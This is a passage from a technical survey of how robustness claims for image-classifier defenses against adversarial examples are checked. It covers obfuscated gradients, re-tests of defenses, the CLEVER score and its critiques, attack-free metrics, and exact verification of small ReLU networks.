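The paper that proposed random resizing had called an attack that accounted for many more random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the image fooled the system ten times out of ten.

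Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense repeats a calculation many times before classifying the image. One countermeasure is to search over a different variable. Suppose the defense moves each image to the nearest one that a generator h can produce from a short code z. Images of the form h(z) should then pass through the defense unchanged, so the attacker can search over z and skip the repeated calculation. Athalye and colleagues used this method to show that adversarial examples exist among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. For PixelDefend they used BPDA instead.

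| Defense | Gradients | Images | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, including JPEG | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
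| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the rows do not form a ranking. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defense. The 0% results for thermometer encoding and the input transformations are for those methods alone, though their designers also combined them with adversarial training.

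The PixelDefend results are especially persuasive because SPSA and BPDA work differently and both left accuracy at about 10% or less. Later defenses clean up images in a similar way using diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that two of these defenses also performed worse than their designers claimed when the attack used exact gradients and averaged over the randomness.

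### Mistakes and gaps in the re-tests

The figures from a re-test are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. Defense-GAN's claimed accuracy under attack was 96%, and Athalye and colleagues lowered it only to 55% because the defense moved their adversarial examples slightly before classifying them. In the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues searched among the generator's images while averaging over added noise, which lowered accuracy to 3% with the same limit on perturbation size. The 2018 figure had therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 52 percentage points.

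A re-test can also attack the wrong version of a defense. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers averaged the outputs of several runs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 re-test had left out this averaging and changed another setting to compensate. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack failed on most images, even with more than 10,000 steps.

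But images made to fool the undefended network also fooled the correct version 70% of the time, which suggested that its gradients were hindering the attack. Dhillon and Carlini then computed gradients on the network without pruning but tested each image on the pruned network, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The original conclusion was still correct, although the evidence for it had been faulty. Dhillon and Carlini could find the mistake only because both groups had released their code.

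### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones. An iterated attack should do better, so it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on distortion does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
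- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Some of these signs were visible in the original papers. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was 80% accurate under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial images transferred from another network. An attack with no limit on distortion fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense did not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) refuted this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, using parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. The defense shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget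 of 4/255, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had actually reduced robustness by at least 6 points.

The checklist probably missed this because the noise weakened PGD without disabling it. PGD still lowered accuracy more than FGSM, which left it at 71.24%, so the attacks ranked in the expected order. The signs are good at revealing an attack that has stopped working, but a weakened attack can miss many adversarial examples without triggering them.

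Agreement between PGD and SPSA is not conclusive either. Gomes measured the accuracy of a defense called Feature Scatter at 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. PGD without a budget fooled it on every image. Gomes's SPSA search, with 256 patterns and 15 steps, was much smaller than the one Uesato and colleagues used, but the example still weakens the inference from their control case. Later attacks failed to lower the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by much, which is better evidence that those networks are robust.

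Researchers still use both checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its defense behaves as expected without obfuscated gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) treats SPSA being weaker than PGD as confirmation that most of its models do not mask gradients. The check did expose masking in one type of model, but this SPSA averaged only 16 or 32 patterns. The images were much smaller than ImageNet's and needed fewer, but SPSA might still have done worse than PGD simply because the search was too short.

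### Would the test have found them?

Uesato and colleagues suggest a different way to judge an evaluation, which is to suppose that the defense has adversarial examples and ask, "would the adversarial evaluation detect these inputs?" Reading the design gives part of the answer. If the attack optimizes against a substitute for the real system, the images it finds may not fool the real system, however long the search runs. If the system contains rounding or a long chain of repeated calculations, gradient search is likely to work poorly. Uesato and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which evaluations would fail, and they were right about all five defenses. However, they had picked the defenses to illustrate the point, so the result doesn't show how reliable the reasoning is in general.

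Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack is strong enough by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them. For each test image, they sample some slightly changed versions well inside the perturbation budget and others at its edge. They keep the whole defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to put the inner images in one class and the edge images in the other. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge image is an adversarial example within the budget. They then run the original attack on the modified network. If the attack fails, it is too weak, because an adversarial example is known to exist.

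They applied this test, with a pass mark of 95%, to 13 published defenses whose original evaluations were all flawed. Eleven evaluations failed. One found the planted examples for only 4% of images, and its code showed that the network's behavior changed during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and cut the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

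Two flawed evaluations passed the test, which shows that a pass proves little. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a hard version of the test and comparing the attack with random search. However, a version that is too hard can fail an attack that is strong enough for the real defense. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defenses they targeted, which suggests that even stronger attacks on those defenses may exist.

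*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents a complementary check, with six indicators that a program can compute while a gradient attack runs. They test for known types of search failure, such as vanishing gradients, and do not require a modified network.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used planted examples to check the evaluation of a defense that combines predictions from several noisy, resized copies of an image. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack and argued that its gradients looked meaningful to people, as those of robust networks often do. The original evaluation found only 60% of the planted examples, so its failure to find adversarial examples on the real network was weak evidence of robustness. An adaptive attack then lowered accuracy from 62% to 11%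 on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of this re-test had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. The planted examples gave good reason to distrust the 62% before anyone had a better attack, but they could not show whether the true figure was 50% or 5%.

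## CLEVER, a robustness score computed without running an attack

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score that uses gradients at random points around an image to estimate how much the image can change before the network's prediction changes. CLEVER doesn't search for adversarial examples, so a badly tuned search can't distort the result. But the score still depends on informative gradients, and it can overstate robustness for much the same reasons that an attack can.

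### A bound from the margin and the steepest slope

Suppose a network assigns an image x₀ to class c, and let j be some other class. Write g for the difference between the two scores:

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

At x₀ this difference is the margin of c over j. Class j can overtake c only where g falls below zero, so we need to know how quickly g can fall. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the steepest rate at which g changes anywhere in a region, per unit of distance. For any change δ that stays in the region:

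g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays at or above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is at most g(x₀)/L. Repeating this for every other class and taking the smallest result gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion:

β_L = min over j ≠ c of [ f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀) ] / L_j

The bound is exact for a linear model. Model A in the earlier example has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 5 everywhere, so the bound is 1/5, which is the model's true minimum distortion. In a neural network the gradient varies, but the bound is calculated as if the margin shrank at the steepest rate all the way to the boundary, so it is usually lower than the minimum distortion.

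L equals the largest gradient norm in the region. For ℓ2 distortion, this norm is the ordinary length of the gradient, and for ℓ∞ distortion, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Weng and colleagues proved that the bound also holds for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have corners where no gradient exists. They use a local constant, the steepest slope within a distance R of the image, because a constant for the whole input space usually gives a bound too small to be useful. The local constant doesn't cover changes larger than R, so the bound can't exceed R.

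### Estimating the steepest slope from random points

Computing the margin takes one run of the network, but nobody can check the gradient at every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. CLEVER estimates the maximum as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, compute the gradient norm of g at each, and keep the largest.
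2. Do this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its upper limit, a, as the estimate of L.
4. Report g(x₀)/a, or 5 if that is smaller.

This is the score for one target class. The untargeted score is the lowest over all the other classes.

If the margin is 2 and the estimated constant is 5, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. But if the true constant is 8, the theorem guarantees only 2/8 = 0.25, and an adversarial example could exist at a distance of 0.3. Underestimating the constant therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, just as a weak attack does.

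The third step is an attempt to avoid this. The largest of 512,000 sampled gradients is almost certainly smaller than the largest in the whole ball, so Weng and colleagues turn to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable distribution, it must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit:

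G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

A goodness-of-fit test did not reject this distribution for at least 93% of images on every network, so it describes the sampled maxima well. The good fit doesn't show that a is the steepest slope in the ball, because the sampled points may all miss a small region where the slope is steeper.

High dimensions make such misses likely. In a d-dimensional ball of radius R, the share of the volume within distance r of the center is (r/R)^d. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so when R is 5, fewer than one in seven million uniformly random points lies within an ℓ2 distance of 4.9 from the image. Nearly all the sampled points are therefore almost exactly 5 away. In the paper's own tests, an attack fooled the MNIST networks at average distances between 1.1 and 2.7, and CLEVER takes almost no samples that close to the image.

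A CLEVER score can be above or below the minimum distortion, because the bound itself tends to be too low while the estimate of the slope tends to make the score too high. An attack's distortion is at least known to be an upper bound on the minimum.

CLEVER also takes a lot of computation. On a single graphics card, one batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so 500 batches take about 24 and 74 minutes, respectively, for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

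### Results on 11 networks

Weng and colleagues compared the score with two attacks on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks. One was an iterated version of FGSM. The other, the Carlini–Wagner attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the average distortions cover all the images tested.

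Each image had three target classes: the one the network considered least likely, a random one, and the runner-up to the correct class. The table gives average ℓ2 results for six of the networks, with the Carlini–Wagner distortion first and the CLEVER score second. "Bounded ReLU" is a defense that caps the output of each unit.

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|
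| MNIST, 7 layers | 2.377 / 1.257 | 2.005 / 1.227 | 1.504 / 0.987 |
| MNIST, 7 layers, bounded ReLU | 2.349 / **3.312** | 1.923 / **2.565** | 1.404 / **1.583** |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 2.575 / 1.409 | 1.833 / 1.432 | 1.128 / **1.383** |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 1.123 / 0.620 | 0.673 / 0.597 | 0.262 / **0.599** |
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 / 0.357 | 0.647 / 0.299 | 0.212 / 0.134 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 / 0.524 | 0.595 / 0.466 | 0.287 / 0.234 |

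The score should be a lower bound, so it should never exceed the distortion of a successful attack. But in five of the 33 combinations of network and target, shown in bold, the average score exceeds the attack's distortion, so the score must be too high for at least some images in each. On the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the runner-up class is more than double the attack's distortion.

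Averages can also hide errors on single images. On Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distortion for 25% of images when the attack targeted the least likely class, 23% when it targeted a random class and 15% when it targeted the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. These shares are minimums, because a stronger attack would find smaller distortions and show that more scores were too high.

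On the ImageNet networks, the ℓ∞ score never exceeded the attack's distortion and was far lower. On ResNet-50 with a random target, the score averaged 0.002, while the iterated attack needed a distortion of 0.012. Weng and colleagues suggest that such a large gap may mean that a more effective attack exists. It could equally mean that the bound is loose, and the score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

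On MNIST, the bounded ReLU defense raised the average untargeted ℓ2 score from 0.721 to 0.833, although the attack's distortion fell from 1.500 to 1.337. The defense therefore improves robustness according to the score but reduces it according to the attack. This doesn't prove that the score ranks the two networks wrongly, because 1.500 is only an upper bound on the ordinary network's minimum distortion. But the bounded ReLU network's score also changed the most with the number of batches, which is another reason to distrust it.

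### Defensive distillation

The paper also presents defensive distillation as a way to improve the score. To apply it, a developer trains a network, then trains it again on the probabilities the first version produced instead of on plain labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed this to a reduction in gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that it also withstood the FGSM attack.

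The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why those attacks had failed. A network's last step, the softmax, turns its class scores into probabilities. Distillation makes the scores so large that small changes in the image barely change the probabilities, so an unmodified attack fails. After shrinking the scores and making two other minor changes, Carlini and Wagner made the network give a wrong answer of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their stronger attacks, published the following month, succeeded on every image whether or not the network was distilled. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defense and proposes a revised version.

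This history was public when Weng and colleagues tested the defense in 2018. On MNIST, distillation raised the average untargeted ℓ2 score by 20%, from 0.721 to 0.865, but raised the Carlini–Wagner distortion by only 3%, from 1.500 to 1.548. In the ℓ∞ norm, the score rose by 11%, while the distortions found by both attacks fell slightly. The defense did better on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 score rose by 81% and the Carlini–Wagner distortion by 46%.

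Weng and colleagues concluded that the defense does make networks more resilient. The attack results on CIFAR-10 give some support for this, though a higher distortion could also mean that the distilled network was harder for the attack to search. Distilled networks were certainly harder for the iterated version of FGSM, which needed 250 steps on the CIFAR-10 one and 500 on the MNIST one to succeed on every image, compared with 50 elsewhere. On MNIST, the best available attack shows almost no improvement in robustness that the score could reflect.

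### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple way to earn a high score without becoming robust. Take a fragile network g and round each pixel value before the network receives it:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

Here ceil rounds up to the next whole number, and c sets the number of steps. With c = 255, the rounding leaves 8 bits of precision, the usual precision of a digital image, so the network behaves almost as before and remains fragile. But a plot of h is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps. A random point falls on a flat part with probability 1, and the gradient there is zero. The gradient is therefore zero at all 512,000 samples, as it would be if the output never changed, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

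A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. The theorem then applies, but the true constant is enormous and the correct bound is close to zero. CLEVER's estimate can reflect this only if a sampled pixel value lands on a ramp, and a designer can make the ramps as narrow as they like. The 512,000 random versions of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps take up one trillionth of each step, the chance that any of these values lands on a ramp is about 0.16%.

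Rounding also happens in networks that nobody designed to hide gradients. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so any function it computes is either constant or changes in tiny jumps. Strictly speaking, no network whose output varies meets the theorem's condition. This matters in practice when a unit saturates, meaning its output is so close to its limit that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Saturation then affects CLEVER in a similar way to the staircase.

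Goodfellow adds that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails this way. A user who knows about a staircase can remove it and may then get a reasonable estimate, but a user who doesn't know about it can't tell whether a high score means that the network is robust or that the method has failed.

All these cases illustrate a more general objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". An estimate that may be too high can't rule out any attack, even if it is usually close. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accepts this argument and says CLEVER has a "soundness problem". The objection applies even without gradient masking, since Inception-v3 and the MNIST network with one hidden layer had no defense and their scores were still too high for some images.

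### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that their method can deal with gradient masking. They made four points.

CLEVER uses the logits, which are the class scores before the softmax, so saturation of the softmax can't affect the score. This is a good answer to Goodfellow's concern about saturation in the case of defensive distillation. If distillation simply multiplied every logit by 100, the margin and the steepest slope would both grow a hundredfold and the score would stay the same. But he was concerned with saturated units anywhere in the network, and using the logits doesn't help with those in earlier layers.

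They also argue that sampling many points over a wide area helps the score capture gradients beyond the region around the image where gradients are misleading. This is probably right for the masking that one-step adversarial training produces, which an attack can also overcome by starting with a random step. Wider sampling doesn't help with a staircase function, because it is flat almost everywhere.

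For layers with no useful gradient, they used BPDA, from Athalye and colleagues, substituting the identity function for the rounding step. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with and without two defenses that round or compress the image. Both defenses lowered the average score, by 19% to 28% depending on the target class, so hiding gradients no longer raised the score.

Replacing the staircase with a smoother substitute solves the original problem if the evaluator knows the staircase is there. But spotting an obstruction and choosing a suitable replacement takes the same skill as designing an adaptive attack. If the evaluator misses the obstruction, the score will be too high. The replacement also weakens the theory, because the theorem concerns the slope of the real network, while the sampled gradients now come from the substitute.

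Finally, they argue that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, and that Goodfellow's concern applies to black-box settings, where an evaluator estimates gradients from small differences in the output. This misreads the counterexample, because the exact gradient of a staircase is also zero almost everywhere. Full access to the network helps only if the evaluator uses it to find and replace the staircase.

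The reply does not turn the estimate into a bound. It does propose a second version of the score, which combines the gradient norm b at the image itself with the largest curvature a in the surrounding ball. For a margin γ, the bound is:

( −b + √(b² + 2aγ) ) / a

The evaluator needs to sample only the curvature, but must again estimate a maximum over a region that nobody can search completely. On a small CIFAR-10 network with random targets, the first version's scores averaged 0.049 and the second's 0.036, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation of 0.264.

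### Checking a score against attacks

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a widely used software library that includes CLEVER among its standard metrics. The usual evidence that such a metric gives correct results is that they agree with the results of attacks. Weng and colleagues present the match between CLEVER scores and the distortions from powerful attacks as a main result.

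An attack can validly refute a score presented as a lower bound by succeeding with a smaller perturbation. Weng and colleagues used attacks this way to reject an older method of estimating the Lipschitz constant, which produced a score of 9.619 for the ordinary 7-layer MNIST network, although the attack had needed a perturbation of only 2.005. Their own scores for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU also fail this test.

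Agreement between a robustness score and an attack is limited evidence that the score is accurate. If the attack misses most of the adversarial examples on a fragile network, an accurate score will disagree with it, while a score that overestimates robustness in the same way will agree. A high correlation therefore shows that the score predicts the attack's results, including its mistakes, with little computation.

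The problem is more serious for scores with less theory behind them. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures how a network arranges unaltered images in its feature space, the list of numbers it computes just before classifying an image. The score is lower when images of one class lie close together and different classes lie far apart, and a lower score is supposed to mean a more robust network. Computing it takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 16 to 31 seconds for a PGD attack.

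Two networks that produce the same features for the test images get the same ROBY score, even if they respond differently to slightly changed versions of those images. One could be robust and the other fragile, so the evidence for the score has to come from experiments. Chen and colleagues treat PGD's success rate as the "gold standard" and report correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with it across ten networks on each of three datasets.

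The score changed much less with adversarial training, the defense with the best evidence. On CIFAR-10, it improved only from 0.2088 to 0.2061 for ResNet101 and got worse for MobileNetV2, from 0.3480 to 0.3567. Scores for the ten ordinary networks ranged from about 0.21 to 0.63. When Chen and colleagues computed the score on adversarial images, ResNet101 improved much more clearly, from 0.4353 to 0.2273, but producing those images requires an attack.

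### Attack-free scores in 2025 and 2026

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose a similar score. Let InterD be the average distance from the center of each class to the overall center in feature space, and IntraD the average distance from an image to the center of its own class:

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

Song and colleagues validated RDI against the average success rate of four attacks. On each of five image datasets, RDI ranked the ordinary networks in the same order as the attacks did. ROBY did much worse here than in its own paper. Among six MNIST networks, for example, it rated MobileNetV2 the least robust, although MobileNetV2 had the second-lowest attack success rate. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to ROBY's rescaling of distances separately within each network, which makes its scores hard to compare across networks.

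The reference attacks were weak, however. On CIFAR-10, PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.025 from its starting point. It fooled six undefended networks on between 73% and 91% of images. In Gomes's tests, PGD fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image with a budget of 8/255, less than a third as large. A stronger attack would probably have fooled all six networks on almost every image. If so, their true robust accuracies are nearly equal, and the ranking that RDI reproduced reflects how often these particular attacks failed.

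*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses RDI to screen networks before running slower attacks, citing RDI's agreement with AutoAttack's rankings (a Kendall rank correlation of at least 0.81, where 1 means the same order). RDI's original validation included one vision transformer and two speech transformers, although Talluri criticizes it for covering only convolutional networks. Screening is a sensible use for such a score as long as the attacks still follow, because a wrong score then wastes time but doesn't become the final result. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes another score, which measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input changes.

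*GREAT Score* (2023) instead averages a score over images from a generative model. Each image's score is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the next most likely class, multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. Misclassified images score zero. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) extend GREAT Score to individual classes and describe each image's score as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the network's answer.

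This score can't be a certificate for an arbitrary network, because it uses only the confidence at the image itself. It also depends on a temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens all of the network's confidences without changing its answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it raised the scores of all five ImageNet networks that Shah and colleagues tested, in one case from 0.280 to 0.575.

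Someone therefore has to choose the temperature. The original method chose the one that best matched rankings from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which made the supposedly attack-free score depend directly on an attack. Shah and colleagues instead choose the temperature at which the score best matches accuracy on unaltered images. They assume that more robust networks also tend to be more accurate, and concede that this may fail across very different architectures. The assumption fails when ordinary networks are included, since Gomes's ordinary network was the most accurate on unaltered images and had no robustness.

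Shah and colleagues still judge the result by its agreement with RobustBench, a leaderboard based on AutoAttack. For 17 CIFAR-10 networks, they report that choosing the temperature in this way raised the rank correlation from 0.662 to 0.871. The scores and accuracies they list for each network give 0.662 before the adjustment but about 0.52 after it, so on those figures the adjustment reduced the agreement.

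Checking CLEVER scores without relying on an attack requires the true minimum distortion. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which Weng also co-wrote, compares the two on small networks, where a program called Reluplex can compute the minimum distortion exactly. It reports that the scores were close to the true values, "albeit without providing certificates". This is better evidence for CLEVER than agreement with any attack, but it covers only networks small enough for an exact calculation.

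## Small networks where the true minimum distortion can be proved

For small networks, a program called a complete verifier can compute the minimum distortion to any chosen precision, so an attack's distortion can be compared with it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used one to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack's distortion was within about 12% of the minimum on average. The error was similar on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, so the attack's results still gave an almost correct comparison of the two.

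### How a complete verifier works

A ReLU unit is active when it passes a positive input on unchanged, and inactive when it outputs zero. If we fix the state of every unit, the network's class scores become linear functions of the pixel values. Checking whether any image within distance δ gets a wrong answer is then a linear programming problem, which the simplex method usually solves quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units.

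*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method so that it can skip most of these combinations. Reluplex gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily lets the pair violate the ReLU rule. It then corrects the violations one at a time. Occasionally it has to split the problem into two cases, one where a unit is active and one where it is inactive. The search either finds a misclassified image within δ or proves that none exists, and such a proof is a certificate for that distance.

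The search can still take exponentially long in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete.

Binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance. Suppose an attack has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.042, so the minimum distortion lies between 0 and 0.042. We run the verifier for a distance of 0.021. If it proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance, the minimum is between 0.021 and 0.042. If it returns an adversarial example, the minimum is at most 0.021. Each answer at least halves the range, so six answers narrow it to less than 0.001, the precision that Carlini and colleagues used.

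### Ten images and two networks

Carlini and colleagues took ten MNIST images and searched for the smallest change that would make a network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 cases. They used an ordinary network with 97% accuracy and fewer than 100 hidden units, and a second version trained against PGD. They measured distance in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find a starting point for each search.

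Reluplex often ran out of time, so the table covers only the cases it finished. The last column averages the improvement over the attack in each case, so it differs from the improvement calculated from the average distances.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Attack's distance | Proved minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
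| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the six ℓ1 cases on the ordinary network. Reluplex mostly finished the ℓ∞ cases where an adversarial example was close, so the 38 it finished are not typical. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on those but 0.063 on all 90. We don't know how accurate the attack was on the other 52. Reluplex finished far more cases on the adversarially trained network, and Carlini and colleagues could not explain why. They suspected that fewer of this network's units switched between active and inactive, but found no significant difference.

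In many individual cases, the minimum distortion was 30% or 40% lower than the distortion the attack found. The attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum, where no small change could bring the adversarial example closer to the original input, although a closer example existed elsewhere. The attack found the closest example when it started a small step toward it, but starting from random steps did not help significantly. Evaluators usually restart an attack in case one search was unlucky, but this finding suggests that they could do so many times and still overestimate the minimum distortion.

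The errors also clustered on particular images. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proved distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target digit. On such images, gradient descent initially moved away from the closest adversarial example for most targets. The 90 cases are therefore not independent checks of the attack, and ten images are a small sample for estimating its average error.

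Later comparisons used more images or more attacks. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) compared the distances found by attacks with exact ℓ2 distances on 50 MNIST images. The attacks were close to the optimum on about 70% of the images and significantly worse on the rest, with a few large errors. Marro and Lombardi combined seven attacks, and the combination overestimated the exact distance by an average of only 2.0% to 4.7% on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A straight-line fit predicted the exact distances from the attacks' distances with an R² above 0.99. An evaluator could correct for an error this regular, but only on networks similar to those where someone has already computed the exact distances.

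### Why the comparison survived

Reluplex finished 35 of the ℓ∞ cases on both networks. For these, the average minimum distortion was 0.039 on the ordinary network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one. The attack reported 0.042 and 0.18:

proved ratio: 0.165 / 0.039 ≈ 4.2

attack's ratio: 0.18 / 0.042 ≈ 4.3

Both distances from the attack were too high, but the ratio between them was nearly right. If an attack overestimates the first network's distance by a factor k₁ and the second's by a factor k₂, then:

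attack's ratio = true ratio × k₂ / k₁

Here k₁ is about 1.08 and k₂ about 1.09, so the errors almost cancel. Because the published averages are rounded, the two ratios could be identical or differ by several percent.

The proofs show that adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial examples about four times farther away on these cases. No attack could have shown this, because the training might have made the network harder to attack without making it more robust, as one-step training often does. The exact factor depends on which cases are selected. Over all 90 cases, the attack's average distance was 0.063 without adversarial training and 0.219 with it, a ratio of 3.5.

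The average also hides the 7 cases out of 35 in which adversarial training did harm, reducing the minimum distortion by 12.8% on average. An attack that is sometimes off by 40% can't reliably detect a change that small on a single image, even if it compares the averages correctly.

The comparison fails when k₂/k₁ is far enough from 1 to outweigh the true difference. To reverse the order in this study, the attack would have had to overestimate the ordinary network's distance by a factor more than four times as large as the other's. If two networks differed by only 5%, an attack that was exact on the more robust one and 12% too high on the other would reverse their ranking, as happened with the two linear models. Gradient masking can cause much larger errors on one network alone. The attack was similarly accurate on the two networks in this study, but an evaluator can't assume the same for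 a new defense.

### Exact robust accuracy on a whole test set

Success rates at a fixed budget need only one answer per image, so a verifier can cover many more images. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the problem as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit's input x lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. They add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and require that the output y satisfies:

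y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

When a is 1, these constraints force y to equal x, and when a is 0, they force y to be zero. If no allowed change to the image can switch the unit between active and inactive, the program can leave out a, which means one fewer choice to search over. On one MNIST network with 4,804 units, only about 121 units per image needed this variable, and each image took 3.5 seconds on average. A PGD-trained network with the same architecture needed it for about 546 units and took 136 seconds per image. The time therefore depends on the network's training as well as its size.

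The table compares the robust accuracy of five MNIST networks under PGD with their true robust accuracy. All five were trained to minimize a proved upper bound on the loss. The budget in each row is an ℓ∞ limit on changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
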